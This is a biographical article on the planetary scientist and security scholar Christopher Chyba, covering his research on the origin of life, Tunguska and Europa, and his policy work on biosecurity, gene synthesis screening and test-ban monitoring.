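# Christopher Chyba: from planetary science to nuclear security policy at Princeton

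## How did Chyba become a planetary scientist, and what did he find?

Christopher F. Chyba, born in Baltimore in 1959, is an American planetary scientist and scholar of international security at Princeton University. His scientific research is mostly in astrobiology, the study of how life begins and where in the universe it could exist. His policy work concerns nuclear weapons, arms control and dangerous disease, and for much of his career he has held positions in both fields at once. Dates up to 2020 come from his CV (Chyba, 2020), and later dates come from his current Princeton University biography, *Christopher F. Chyba*.

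- 1991: doctorate in astronomy, Cornell University
- 1991–1993: research associate at two NASA centres, Ames and Goddard
- 1993–1995: the White House, first on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, then at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology
- 1995–1996: visiting scientist, Princeton
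- 1996–1998: assistant professor of planetary sciences, University of Arizona
- 1998–2005: holder of the Carl Sagan Chair, a post for research on extraterrestrial life, at the SETI Institute, a Californian research organisation named after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence
- 1999–2005: associate professor at Stanford and co-director of its Center for International Security and Cooperation (Stanford CISAC)
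- 2005 onward: professor at Princeton
- 2009–2017: member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, under President Obama
- 2020–2021: national security and foreign policy team of the Biden-Harris transition
- January 2023 to January 2025: special government employee in OSTP's national security division
- Today: professor of astrophysical sciences and Dwight D. Eisenhower Professor in International Affairs, Princeton

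### From physics to planets

Chyba's interest in policy predates his scientific career. He entered Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 1977 and majored in physics, with minors in mathematics and philosophy. In 1980, while still an undergraduate, he published an essay comparing the dispute over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, with attempts in the 1930s by the physicist Leo Szilard and others to keep research on nuclear fission from the Nazis. Biology and nuclear weapons later became the two subjects of his policy work. He wrote his senior thesis in political science, on US sales of military-support equipment to China, and the journal *Asian Survey* published it in 1981.

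A Marshall Scholarship then took him to Trinity College, Cambridge, where he earned a second bachelor's degree, in mathematics, and a master's in the history and philosophy of science, with a dissertation on whether consciousness plays any part in quantum measurement. In the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *Extraterrestrial organic molecules, the heavy bombardment, and the terrestrial origins of life*, Chyba (1991) describes deciding one Saturday morning in the spring of 1984 not to stay in theoretical physics. He loved the elegance of field theory but did not want to spend years on nothing else, and he had noticed that he kept drifting to the biology shelves in the bookshop, especially to the few books on the origin of life. He found Carl Sagan's research in a Cornell brochure. Sagan was famous for the television series *Cosmos*, but Chyba had not seen any of it. The research covered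 the organic clouds of Saturn's moon Titan, the chemistry of comets, and "several subjects connected with exobiology".

He visited Cornell that summer and wrote to Sagan. Bergstein (2001), in an Associated Press profile, dates the letter to 1985. Chyba gives no date for it but recalls first hearing from Sagan early in 1985. His flat had no telephone, so his father sent a telegram telling him to call Sagan collect.

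At Cornell he joined the Voyager imaging team for the spacecraft's flybys of Uranus (1986) and Neptune (1989). By 1987 he and Sagan were writing together in *Nature* about organic matter in Halley's comet. One of their notes was titled "Cometary organics but no evidence for bacteria", and its caution is fairly typical of his later work. In July 1991, between defending his thesis and receiving the degree, he was above the Arctic Circle in Siberia with a Soviet-American team, looking for living bacteria in three-million-year-old permafrost.

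### Organic matter from space

In his thesis, Chyba asked where the carbon compounds in the first living things came from. Fossils show that life existed by 3.5 billion years ago. The Moon's craters, dated from returned rock samples, record an early bombardment 100 to 1,000 times heavier than today's, which died down only at about that time. Life therefore began while large objects were still striking the Earth. In *The violent environment of the origin of life*, Chyba (1993) wrote that a few of the impacts probably carried enough energy to boil away the whole ocean and sterilise the ground to a depth of hundreds of metres. But comets and asteroids also brought carbon, nitrogen and, with much more difficulty, intact organic molecules.

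In a 1992 paper in *Nature*, Chyba and Sagan estimated the yearly supply of organic matter from three kinds of source: delivery from space, synthesis by the shock of impacts, and synthesis by other energy such as ultraviolet light and electrical discharges. Many earlier writers had argued only that comets may have mattered to the origin of life because they fell on the Earth and were rich in the organics that life needed.

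Comets may be as much as a quarter organic matter by mass, and some meteorites several percent, but most of the incoming mass is in large bodies that hit too hard for their organic molecules to survive. Even an object 100 metres in radius does not slow down enough in the present atmosphere. For a comet of that size to deliver a good part of its organic matter intact, the early Earth would have needed a carbon dioxide atmosphere of about ten bars, ten times today's surface pressure. That leaves dust as the main source. Grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre in radius decelerate gently, and roughly a tenth of their mass is organic. Chyba and Sagan took an existing estimate of the organic matter that reaches the Earth in dust today and scaled it up in proportion to the lunar cratering record.

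The amount of organic material made on Earth depends on what the early atmosphere contained. In a reducing atmosphere, which is rich in hydrogen compounds such as methane, shocks and ultraviolet light readily make organic molecules, and each produces more than the dust supplies. In an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and nitrogen, with about one hydrogen molecule for every ten of carbon dioxide, net production falls by a factor of about 500. Dust and ultraviolet synthesis are then the largest sources, and with even less hydrogen, dust may be the largest.

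Chyba thought the second kind of atmosphere more likely because of when the Earth's core formed. Volcanoes would have given off carbon as methane while metallic iron remained in the mantle, and as carbon dioxide once the iron had sunk to the core. Isotope evidence suggested that the core was essentially complete by 4.4 billion years ago. The case for dust therefore depends partly on when the iron sank and partly on how one fits a curve to a handful of lunar craters. Published curves differed by a factor of about 800 in the mass they implied was falling on Earth 4.4 billion years ago. Chyba used the amount of iron-loving elements in the mantle to set an upper limit on the total, which ruled out the steepest curve and left simple ones that differed by a factor of about four.

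Researchers still cite the inventory, including in papers from 2023 and 2024 on samples from the asteroid Ryugu and on microbes that can grow on extraterrestrial carbon. The ranking of sources depends on the composition of the early atmosphere, which remained unsettled, and Chyba returned to that question in commentaries for *Science* in 2005 and 2010.

### The Tunguska explosion

His best-known paper on the recent Earth also concerned large impactors. In *The 1908 Tunguska explosion*, Chyba, Thomas and Zahnle (1993) concluded that an ordinary stony asteroid could explain the explosion over Tunguska in central Siberia, which flattened some 2,200 square kilometres of forest on 30 June 1908. An icy comet had been an appealing explanation because nobody has found sizeable meteorites around the epicentre, which the first expedition reached 19 years later. They put the energy at 10 to 20 megatons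 of high explosive and the height at about 10 kilometres, and called such an explosion typical for stony bodies tens of metres in radius.

Their calculation was simple. Boslough (2007), a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, describes it as combining ablation (the stripping of the surface by heat), aerodynamic drag and mechanical deformation. The asteroid enters the atmosphere at about 15 kilometres per second. Air piles up in front of it and leaves a near-vacuum behind, so the pressure on the front is roughly the density of the air times the square of the speed. That pressure is about 9 megapascals at a height of 25 kilometres and about ten times as much at 10 kilometres. As the asteroid descends, the pressure eventually exceeds the strength of the rock and causes it to fail.

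The broken mass then spreads sideways. Boslough and Crawford (2008), in *Low altitude airbursts and the impact threat*, describe a feedback for the comet fragments that struck Jupiter, in which the body meets more drag as it widens and the air pressure widens it further. Researchers call this the pancake model. Because the air also gets exponentially denser on the way down, this runaway spreading happens over a short stretch of the path. The body loses most of its energy there, which people on the ground see as an explosion.

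The energy itself is the energy of motion, ½*mv*². Round figures for a stony asteroid give the scale. A sphere 60 metres across with a density of 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre has a mass of about 4 × 10⁸ kilograms. At 15,000 metres per second it carries

½ × (4 × 10⁸) × (15,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules,

and since a megaton is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, this comes to about 11 megatons. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so a body 74 metres across would already reach 20.

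The height of the burst distinguishes the asteroid from the other candidates. According to Chyba and colleagues, comets and carbonaceous asteroids of the right energy break up too high, while typical iron objects reach the ground and leave a crater.

Later work has mostly supported the stony asteroid. APS's *June 30, 1908* (2018), a history column of the American Physical Society, reports a strong consensus for an asteroid-like body, and later modelling by NASA favours a stony object 50 to 80 metres across with an energy of 10 to 30 megatons. The energy is more contested. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia supercomputers offer new explanation of Tunguska disaster*, the fireball carries so much energy downward that 3 to 5 megatons would have been enough to cause the damage. Robertson and Mathias (2018), in *Hydrocode simulations of asteroid airbursts and constraints for Tunguska*,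 found both asteroids and comets plausible over a wide range of properties, so the 1993 argument against a comet now looks weaker than its argument for a stony asteroid.

The subject led Chyba back to arms control. In 1998 he and two co-authors examined whether meteorite impacts could cause ambiguities in monitoring the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear test explosions.

### What could feed life on Europa?

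Europa, one of Jupiter's large moons, has a shell of ice and very probably a salty ocean beneath it. The best evidence for the ocean is a magnetic signal, measured by the Galileo spacecraft, that a conducting layer near the surface would explain. Life needs energy as well as water, and sunlight cannot get through kilometres of ice. In 1999 a group of biologists and geologists argued that this would rule out most of the ways organisms on Earth get energy.

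Chyba looked for the missing energy at the surface of the ice. Jupiter's magnetic field accelerates charged particles, which constantly bombard Europa. They split frozen water and carbon dioxide, and the pieces recombine into oxidants, such as oxygen and hydrogen peroxide, and simple organic molecules, such as formaldehyde. If the ice carries both down into the ocean, microbes could live by combining them, much as a fire combines fuel and air. A common soil bacterium, *Hyphomicrobium*, can live on formaldehyde as its only source of carbon. Chyba (1999), in *Free Energy for Life on Europa*, estimated that a single large melting of the ice could feed a bloom of over a billion grams of microbes, but added that such energy sources were "no more than plausibility arguments".

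The full version appeared in *Nature* in January 2000. The Stanford announcement, NASA's *New Findings Support Prospect of Life on Jupiter’s Moon Europa*, gives his estimate as one microbe per cubic centimetre of ocean, against hundreds of thousands in the same volume of water on Earth. Chyba published a correction in *Nature* later that year and reworked the model with the planetary scientist Cynthia Phillips in January 2001.

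The revision depended on two competing processes at the surface. Charged particles knock material off the ice (sputtering), and small meteorites stir it downward (gardening). In 2000 Chyba had assumed sputtering of 0.2 micrometres a year, which would remove two metres of ice in ten million years, while gardening reached at most 10 centimetres. Most of the useful molecules would have been lost before they could be buried. With newer figures, sputtering was ten times slower and gardening reached 1.3 metres, so burial outpaced the loss.

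In *Possible ecosystems and the search for life on Europa*, Chyba and Phillips assumed that the share of hydrogen peroxide observed in the surface ice, 0.13 percent by number of molecules, holds through the whole 1.3-metre layer, and calculated the amount of formaldehyde from the relative yields of the reactions. If the layer sinks into the ocean once every ten million years, it brings about 8 × 10¹³ grams of formaldehyde. That is enough carbon for 3 × 10²⁷ cells over the period, or 3 × 10²⁰ new cells a year. With a turnover time of a thousand years, a figure taken from microbes deep in the Earth's crust, about 3 × 10²³ cells would be alive at any moment. A second estimate, based on the energy of the reaction instead of the carbon, gave about 10²⁴. Spread through an ocean 100 kilometres deep, these totals amount to 0.1 to 1 cell per cubic centimetre, so a lander might have to melt 100 to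 1,000 litres of ice to detect anything. If the cells gathered in the top 100 metres of the ocean, a litre or less might be enough.

All of this depends on whether Europa's surface ice ever reaches the ocean, which nobody knew. In *Life Without Photosynthesis*, a paper in *Science* in June 2001, Chyba and Hand therefore added a source of oxygen that needs no such exchange. The decay of potassium-40, a radioactive isotope present in salt, splits water within the ocean. They estimated that this would produce about 10¹⁰ moles of oxygen a year, roughly a millionth of what photosynthesis makes on Earth, and enough for 10¹⁰ to 10¹² grams of new microbes annually. The figure is rough even for this field, because they scaled it from a model of Earth's early ocean, which had different salts and no ice cover, and the potassium content of Europa's water could be as little as a thousandth of what they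 assumed.

The second idea has held up better than the first. Richter (2025), in *Life in Europa's ocean could feed on rocks' radioactive decay*, reports a new hypothesis of the same type as the second. It follows several findings that Europa's crust is thick and sluggish, which is a problem for any hypothesis that needs the ice to turn over. According to Gizmodo's *Life on Europa Could Feed on This Unexpected Source of Energy*, the new model includes uranium as well as potassium, and their decay could support about 10²⁴ cells. Chyba and Phillips reached the same number as their upper figure by a very different method.

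He did much of this work at the SETI Institute, where he held the Sagan chair from 1998 to 2005. He also directed its Center for the Study of Life in the Universe until 2004, according to the SETI Institute's *Christopher Chyba*. In 2001, the year Chyba received a MacArthur Fellowship, Bergstein reported that Chyba owed about 75 percent of his time to the institute and 40 percent to Stanford. In the summer of 1999, eight years after his doctorate, Chyba went back to school for seven weeks at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to study microbial diversity.

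Chyba also advised NASA in the same years. From 1997 to 1999 he chaired the science definition team for the Europa Orbiter, a spacecraft meant to determine whether Europa's ocean exists. In January 2000 he predicted an answer within ten years. The orbiter never flew, and the evidence for the ocean remains strong but indirect. From February 2004 to December 2005 he chaired a National Research Council committee on how to avoid carrying Earth's microbes to Mars. Chyba and Phillips had already urged the same caution for Europa. They argued that organisms from Earth could conceivably live there, so spacecraft should be clean enough at launch that the chance of contaminating the ocean is very low.

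### Electricity from the Earth's rotation

Chyba's most disputed claim grew out of his work on moons. About a decade before the 2025 experiment, he was studying how a moon might warm up as it moves through its planet's magnetic field, and he wondered whether something similar could happen to an object on the Earth's surface. Part of the Earth's field does not rotate with the planet, so an object sitting still in a Princeton laboratory is moving through that part at about 350 metres per second.

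The textbook answer is that no current can result. The motion pushes on the electrons in a conductor, but they shift until their own electric field exactly cancels the push. In 2016 Chyba and Kevin Hand of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that the proof of this contains hidden assumptions, and that a suitable object could violate them. The object has to be a magnetic shield, so that it distorts the field around it, and a poor enough conductor for the field to diffuse through it. It also has to have the right shape, such as a hollow tube. They calculated that the electrons in such a tube cannot arrange themselves to cancel the push everywhere, so a small voltage remains.

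Two physicists in the Netherlands, Veltkamp and Wijngaarden, tested the idea in 2018 and found no effect. Another critic, Jeener, published an attack on the theory in 2020, and Chyba and Hand replied. They published their own test in March 2025. Schirber's *Attempt to Harness Energy from Earth’s Rotation* describes the apparatus as a hollow cylinder of manganese-zinc ferrite, 30 centimetres long and 2 wide, aligned north–south at 57 degrees to the ground, with an electrode at each end. The team worked in the dark because light can also produce a voltage. They measured 18 microvolts, which is under half a percent of the nearly 5 millivolts that a tube of that length would produce without any cancellation.

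Because the voltage is so small, the controls matter more than the reading. Chyba and colleagues (2025) report in *Experimental demonstration of electric power generation from Earth's rotation through its own magnetic field* that the signal vanished when they turned the apparatus 90 degrees and reversed sign after another 90. A solid cylinder of the same ferrite produced no signal in any position, and neither did a hollow cylinder of a material through which the field diffuses poorly. They found the effect again at a second location. The most troublesome alternative explanation was the Seebeck effect, a voltage that arises when one end of a material is warmer than the other. It accounted for part of the measured voltage, and 18 microvolts remained after they corrected for it.

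Critics are not persuaded that this is enough. Yong Zhu, a microelectronics expert at Griffith University in Australia, told Schirber that many things can produce microvolt signals, including stray capacitance and eddy currents. The theoretical physicist Carlo Rovelli was more open. He said the usual argument from energy conservation does not apply to charges moving inside a solid, though a subtler version might. Scientific American's *Can Earth’s Rotation Generate Electricity?* reports that Wijngaarden credited the team for its care over spurious causes but remained "convinced that the theory of Chyba et al. cannot be correct". It also quotes a supporter, Paul Thomas, who finds the experiment "very convincing". Thomas is a long-standing collaborator of Chyba's who co-wrote the Tunguska paper and a 2015 paper with Chyba and Hand on a related kind of generator, so his verdict counts for less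 than an outsider's would.

The claim does not violate conservation of energy, since the power would come from the Earth's spin. The team calculates that supplying all the world's electricity this way would slow the planet by 7 milliseconds over a century. It is unclear whether the device could ever yield useful power, and Chyba says that having equations for scaling it up is very different from demonstrating that it can be done. When the paper came out, no independent group had reproduced the result, which he named as the next step. Wijngaarden proposed a stricter test, in which the experiment would be run at different latitudes, where the theory predicts different voltages.

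## What did he do in the White House, and why did he come to treat disease as a security problem?

Chyba went to Washington as a White House Fellow in 1993, two years after his doctorate. The program places people early in their careers in senior government offices for a year. From September 1993 to October 1994 he was director for international environmental affairs on the NSC staff. He then moved to OSTP, where he was energy liaison in the division for national security and international affairs until July 1995. Bergstein adds that he worked on nuclear security and arms control in his second year.

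Chyba approached disease as a security problem by way of environmental threats. Foreign-policy specialists had been debating since the end of the Cold War whether environmental problems belonged under national security. In *Biological Terrorism, Emerging Diseases, and National Security* (1998), Chyba set two conditions for including them. Scientists must understand the threat well enough for the proposed solutions to be credible, and the consequences must be large enough to justify the attention of senior officials. He thought that few environmental threats were widely recognized as meeting both conditions, and that new infectious diseases might be the strongest case. He had begun to address the theme in 1995, as the main drafter of the chapter on global threats in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*.

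According to the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, David Satcher chaired the White House interagency group that produced a plan for fighting infectious diseases. Satcher was then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The government convened the group on 14 December 1994. Bergstein writes that Chyba "headed" it, but the official record does not support this. Chyba's clearest contribution was to the presidential directive that followed, PDD NSTC-7, which he worked as a contractor to develop and draft from August 1995 to April 1996. He had left the staff by then and was a visiting scientist at Princeton.

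### The 1996 directive

The interagency group had found that the US government had no funds set aside for disease outbreaks abroad, which the White House acknowledged in its 1995 report. The CDC spent about 65 percent of its budget on infectious disease, but Congress had earmarked about 95 percent of that for AIDS, tuberculosis, sexually transmitted diseases and vaccine-preventable diseases. When a new disease appeared in another country, almost no agency had money free to investigate it.

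Vice President Al Gore announced the directive on 12 June 1996. The official fact sheet, the White House's *Addressing the Threat of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (1996), cites a 22 percent rise in the US death rate from infectious diseases other than AIDS between 1980 and 1992. Most American cities were within a 36-hour flight of anywhere in the world, and many infections take longer than that to produce symptoms. Terrorism takes up a single sentence of the background. The main orders were these:

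- The CDC would coordinate stronger surveillance at home, review quarantine rules at ports of entry, and have a clearer mandate to investigate outbreaks overseas.
- The Defense Department would add global disease surveillance and response to its mission, and make its overseas laboratories available for training foreign epidemiologists.
- The National Institutes of Health would lead research on new tools, with particular attention to drug resistance.
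- The State Department and OSTP would seek support from other governments, and State would negotiate agreements towards a global surveillance network.
- A standing task force under the CDC and OSTP would coordinate the work and report every year.

Progress was faster at home than abroad. In 1999 the CDC began a biological preparedness programme, which created a national stockpile of antibiotics and other drugs. Its budget in fiscal year 2000 was $155 million, which some experts considered a tenth of what was needed, according to Chyba's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Toward Biological Security* (2002). He also described the World Health Organization there as chronically underfunded. Members of Congress introduced a Global Pathogen Surveillance Act in 2002, 2003 and 2005, and the last version would have authorised $35 million to help developing countries detect outbreaks. The Senate majority leader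 sponsored it and the secretary of state supported it, but the House never passed it. In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (2006), Chyba called this an extraordinary failure of national security policy.

The directive came early. *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (2010), an article in *International Security*, places the turning point for disease as an international security issue in 2000, four years later. Chyba pointed to a much older precedent, the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service. The CDC founded it soon after the Korean War began because officials believed they could do little to stop a biological attack but might contain one if they detected it early.

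### An attack that looks like an outbreak

The directive led to a second White House contract, on bioterrorism. Chyba's CV dates it inconsistently. One entry describes a strategy document on preparing for bioterrorism, written in 1996–1997, and another describes a study on improving surveillance for it, written between September 1997 and April 1998. Bergstein dates the contract to 1997. Chyba set out his argument publicly in the 1998 report he wrote for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund.

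The argument starts from the fact that a disease takes days or weeks to produce symptoms, whereas a nuclear or chemical weapon causes casualties at once. Unless the attackers announce themselves or someone catches them in the act, the first sign of a biological attack is sick people in doctors' offices and emergency rooms, many of whom seem to have a bad cold or flu. There is no attack site for the fire crews and specialist response teams that governments rely on after other kinds of attack.

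He had a real case to support this. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon to keep people from voting, and about 750 people fell ill. Health officials at first rejected the idea that the contamination was deliberate, partly because they assumed that terrorists would want publicity. The authorities took more than a year to establish what had happened. Natural outbreaks can also raise suspicions of biological warfare. After plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat, a national newsweekly blamed American biological warfare experiments. The West Nile virus reached New York in 1999, a few months after an Iraqi defector had claimed that Saddam Hussein planned to turn it into a weapon, though the outbreak was apparently natural.

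If an attack looks like an outbreak, the system that detects outbreaks is also the defence against attacks. Chyba wanted to improve that system's sensitivity, which is the likelihood that a doctor will recognise an unusual case, and its connectivity, which is how quickly and accurately the news then reaches state, national and international authorities. Both were poor. In a CDC survey of hospital deaths among previously healthy people under 50, many deaths that looked infectious had no identified cause even after further laboratory work. If doctors cannot explain the illnesses that normally occur, they are unlikely to notice a few more caused by an attack.

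The same delay means that the defence has to extend abroad. An infected traveller can cross the world before feeling ill, and some 140 million people entered the United States by air each year, so border checks could not be enough. In 1972 a single pilgrim brought smallpox back to Yugoslavia, where the government vaccinated 18 million people and quarantined about 10,000 to stop it. Finding such an outbreak where it begins is cheaper and more humane.

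Chyba recognised that treating disease as a security matter has a drawback. Hospital staff may talk freely to a public health investigator but much less freely to one who seems to be working for the police. After the Surat outbreak, the newsweekly named four CDC scientists who had come to study it and called their interest suspicious. Chyba still wanted health, police and intelligence agencies to share warnings. But he thought special teams should probably handle formal investigations of suspicious outbreaks under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

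### Why nuclear strategy fits biology poorly

In the 2002 essay, published after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States, Chyba explained why the country could not simply adapt its nuclear strategy. He ranked weapons by how hard it is to prevent their proliferation, from nuclear weapons, the easiest, through chemical, radiological and biological weapons to cyber-weapons. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large, rare and difficult to hide. International inspectors could therefore do useful work by monitoring about 1,000 facilities. For chemical weapons, the number was over 6,000. For biological weapons, the dangerous material occurs in nature, and the equipment is common in the drug and even the beer industries.

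Deterrence also works less well against biological attacks, because a group that spreads disease may hope to stay unidentified or may not fear retaliation. Chyba recommended a library of DNA from as many relevant strains as possible, so that investigators could trace the source of an outbreak, but he compared this to ballistics, which identifies the weapon and not the person who used it. He had more confidence in deterrence by denial, which means convincing enemies that defences are good enough to make an attack fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea into a national strategy based on detection, attribution and response. Its co-author Michael McQuade served with Chyba on PCAST.

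Chyba still saw value in treaties. In 1998 he had suggested that a right to investigate unusual outbreaks might be the best way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, because weapons programmes have accidents that can expose them. In a 2001 editorial for *Science*, however, he wrote that disease surveillance "cannot substitute for an effective verification regime". The Bush administration had rejected a draft verification protocol that July, after six years of negotiation.

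### The case against preparing for rare attacks

The most serious objection to the programme is that money spent on a hypothetical attack can't be spent on diseases that are already killing people. When Chyba returned to the subject in 2006, about 14 million people a year were dying of infectious disease, most of them in the developing world. An African meeting in October 2005 had declared it "illegitimate" to address biological weapons without also addressing public health. Non-state groups had carried out very few biological attacks, and some arms-control specialists thought analysts had inflated the threat.

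Chyba accepted most of these facts. He warned that "apocalyptic dramatization" attracts attention at first but later damages the issue's credibility, and he wanted analysts to study what terrorists intend as carefully as what they could do. His main answer was to favor measures that are useful whether or not terrorists attack. In the summer of 1999, for instance, crows were dying in New York before anyone had identified West Nile virus, and better communication between veterinarians and health officials could have revealed the outbreak months earlier.

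This argument is a good defence of surveillance but a weaker one of stockpiles. Chyba conceded that natural outbreaks were unlikely to require the national antibiotic reserve, and that smallpox vaccine protects against a disease that no longer exists in nature. It is also impossible to prove that prevention has worked, because the evidence is the absence of an attack. Chyba replied that security officials had faced the same difficulty throughout the Cold War, when they relied on nuclear deterrence.

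Another objection is that making a weapon takes skill. Some nuclear experts hold that hands-on experience, or tacit knowledge, matters more than published designs. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had failed to make an effective biological weapon despite its money and scientists. Chyba thought this barrier would fall in biology as companies packed difficult procedures into kits and machines. He cited undergraduates who had done impressive work with standard genetic parts at a ten-week event in 2004, but this is weak evidence for a claim about weapons. *What rough beast*, an article on synthetic biology and security from the same period, describes the field's aspirations as "largely unfulfilled" and attributes the alarm to a belief in its future progress.

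### Safeguards for gene synthesis

The 2006 article is mostly about biotechnology advancing faster than diplomacy. The speed of DNA synthesis had risen more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000, while diplomats had spent most of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention but never agreed on one. Chyba listed five sources of risk: natural disease, state weapons programmes, non-state groups, individual "hackers" and laboratory accidents. A policy may reduce one risk and increase another, so he wanted governments to judge every measure against all five. For example, research on new pathogens might help a government prepare for terrorism, but other governments could mistake it for a weapons programme and start their own.

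Some scholars wanted to address the problem through international law. *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes oversight of dangerous research under internationally agreed rules. Chyba doubted that governments would negotiate such a system soon. He looked instead to voluntary arrangements that companies could join quickly under public pressure, modeled on the UN Global Compact on corporate responsibility. He also returned to the comparison in his 1980 undergraduate essay. Szilard had failed to restrain the publication of fission research, whereas the biologists of the 1970s had restricted their own experiments, in part because they enlisted the scientific academies from the start.

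One idea in the article came from the Harvard biologist George Church, who suggested in 2005 that manufacturers program DNA synthesis machines to refuse dangerous sequences. Nouri and Chyba (2009) developed it in *Nature Biotechnology*. Most researchers who needed long pieces of DNA ordered them from a few companies, some of which screened their orders. This screening would work only while production remained in a few places. If powerful machines became cheap enough for ordinary laboratories, researchers could make the DNA themselves without placing an order.

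Nouri and Chyba therefore proposed putting the check inside the machine. Governments would first extend their licensing rules from listed organisms to the DNA sequences of those organisms, and the machine's software would then block it from making any listed sequence. Licensed researchers would receive an update that lifted particular restrictions. To reveal tampering, manufacturers might make the machine run only while connected to the internet, or build the check into a chip that they replaced regularly.

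Although Chyba had spent years arguing against nuclear analogies, this proposal borrowed the idea of "proliferation resistance" from nuclear engineering, where plants are designed to make it harder to divert material to weapons. Nouri and Chyba saw that automation had created something a little like a nuclear bottleneck in biology. They acknowledged that machines that run online are more exposed to attack, that harmless strains can closely resemble listed ones, and that many countries had no rules to extend. They presented the safeguard as one strand in a "web of prevention".

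Minshull and Wagner responded to the article in a letter, *Preventing the misuse of gene synthesis* (2009), which the journal printed that September with a reply by Chyba and Nouri. Meanwhile, five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and developed their own common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). By April 2024, a US commission on biotechnology was warning that the spread of small "benchtop" machines could make existing screening easier to bypass, as Nouri and Chyba had foreseen (NSCEB, *Gene Synthesis Screening*, 2024).

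Screening of synthetic DNA orders stopped being purely voluntary in the United States on 5 November 2026. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules to regulate synthetic DNA"), reports that a new national policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, but objected that it leaves out researchers without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that machines already in laboratories remain a risk because the policy covers only new ones. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

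Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone else. Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in January, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would direct the secretary of commerce to regulate gene synthesis. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, urges Congress to close the gap. Its president, Wormuth, argues that AI has made the matter urgent because it now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory technique. This result weakens the old argument that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier, although answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work.

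Two of the difficulties that Nouri and Chyba conceded now look more manageable. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* reports that modern cryptography allows secure central screening even for machines without a network connection. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell in the American market, which would spread screening without a treaty. Chyba had hoped for a similar outcome in 2006, but he expected it to come from public pressure rather than market access.

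### The president's council

President Obama named Chyba to PCAST in April 2009, according to Princeton University, and he served from that August until January 2017. His name is on more than 30 of its reports, on subjects from influenza vaccines to forensic science. He co-chaired two of its working groups. The first, on antibiotic resistance, ran from 2013 to 2015, and the council sent the president a 78-page report on the subject in September 2014. The second, on defence against biological attack, led to a 19-page letter in November 2016.

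Both reports were collective, with 18 named members on the first and 19 on the second, so they cannot be read as Chyba's personal views. But their subjects had long concerned him. The 1996 directive had already singled out drug resistance for research, and in 2002 he had warned that people who dosed themselves with antibiotics after an anthrax scare would speed up resistance. In 2020 he and nine other former members of the council wrote six reports on the COVID-19 pandemic, including one on the role of data in controlling its spread and one on contact tracing.

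His years as an adviser also left him critical of how presidents use scientists. In 2002 he described OSTP, where he had worked, as "inherently weak bureaucratically", because few national security decisions pass through it and its influence depends on how well the science adviser gets on with the president. In a December 2020 article for *War on the Rocks*, he and E. Magistro proposed making the science adviser a full member of the National Security Council and of its Principals Committee.

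## What did he do at the head of Stanford's and Princeton's arms-control centres?

In January 1998, while still at the University of Arizona, Chyba published a short paper with van der Vink and Hennet, *Monitoring the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, that applied his research on impacts to arms control. The treaty depends on a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests, but a large enough meteorite also shakes the ground. They calculated how often meteorite impacts would shake it strongly enough to concern the people watching for tests.

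They started from the known relation between the size of an underground nuclear explosion and its seismic magnitude. In geologically stable regions, where seismic waves travel well, an explosion of *Y* kilotons has a magnitude of

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

About 0.5 percent of the energy of such an explosion goes into seismic waves. They estimated only 0.01 percent for an iron meteorite, based partly on laboratory impacts and missile strikes. A meteorite therefore needs about 50 times as much energy to produce the same signal. A magnitude 4 event could be a nuclear explosion of 0.25 to 1.25 kilotons, depending on the local geology, or an impact of 12.5 to 62.5 kilotons.

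Most meteorites do not matter here because stony bodies of this size usually explode in the air. About one in 20 is iron, and some 70 percent of those land in the sea. The atmosphere slows the rest, so an iron body that arrives with 1 kiloton of energy hits the ground with only 0.2 kilotons. Chyba and his co-authors concluded that an impact would produce a signal in the range of interest about once a decade. They put the typical interval at decades for magnitude 3 and centuries for magnitude 4, and doubted that anyone could reliably give more exact figures.

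One impact a decade is rare compared with the more than 100,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or above each year, but a single ambiguous signal could cause alarm if it came from a suspected proliferator's territory. Monitors also can't ignore weak signals, because a government could muffle a one-kiloton test by detonating it in a large underground cavity, which would reduce its seismic signal to about magnitude 2.5.

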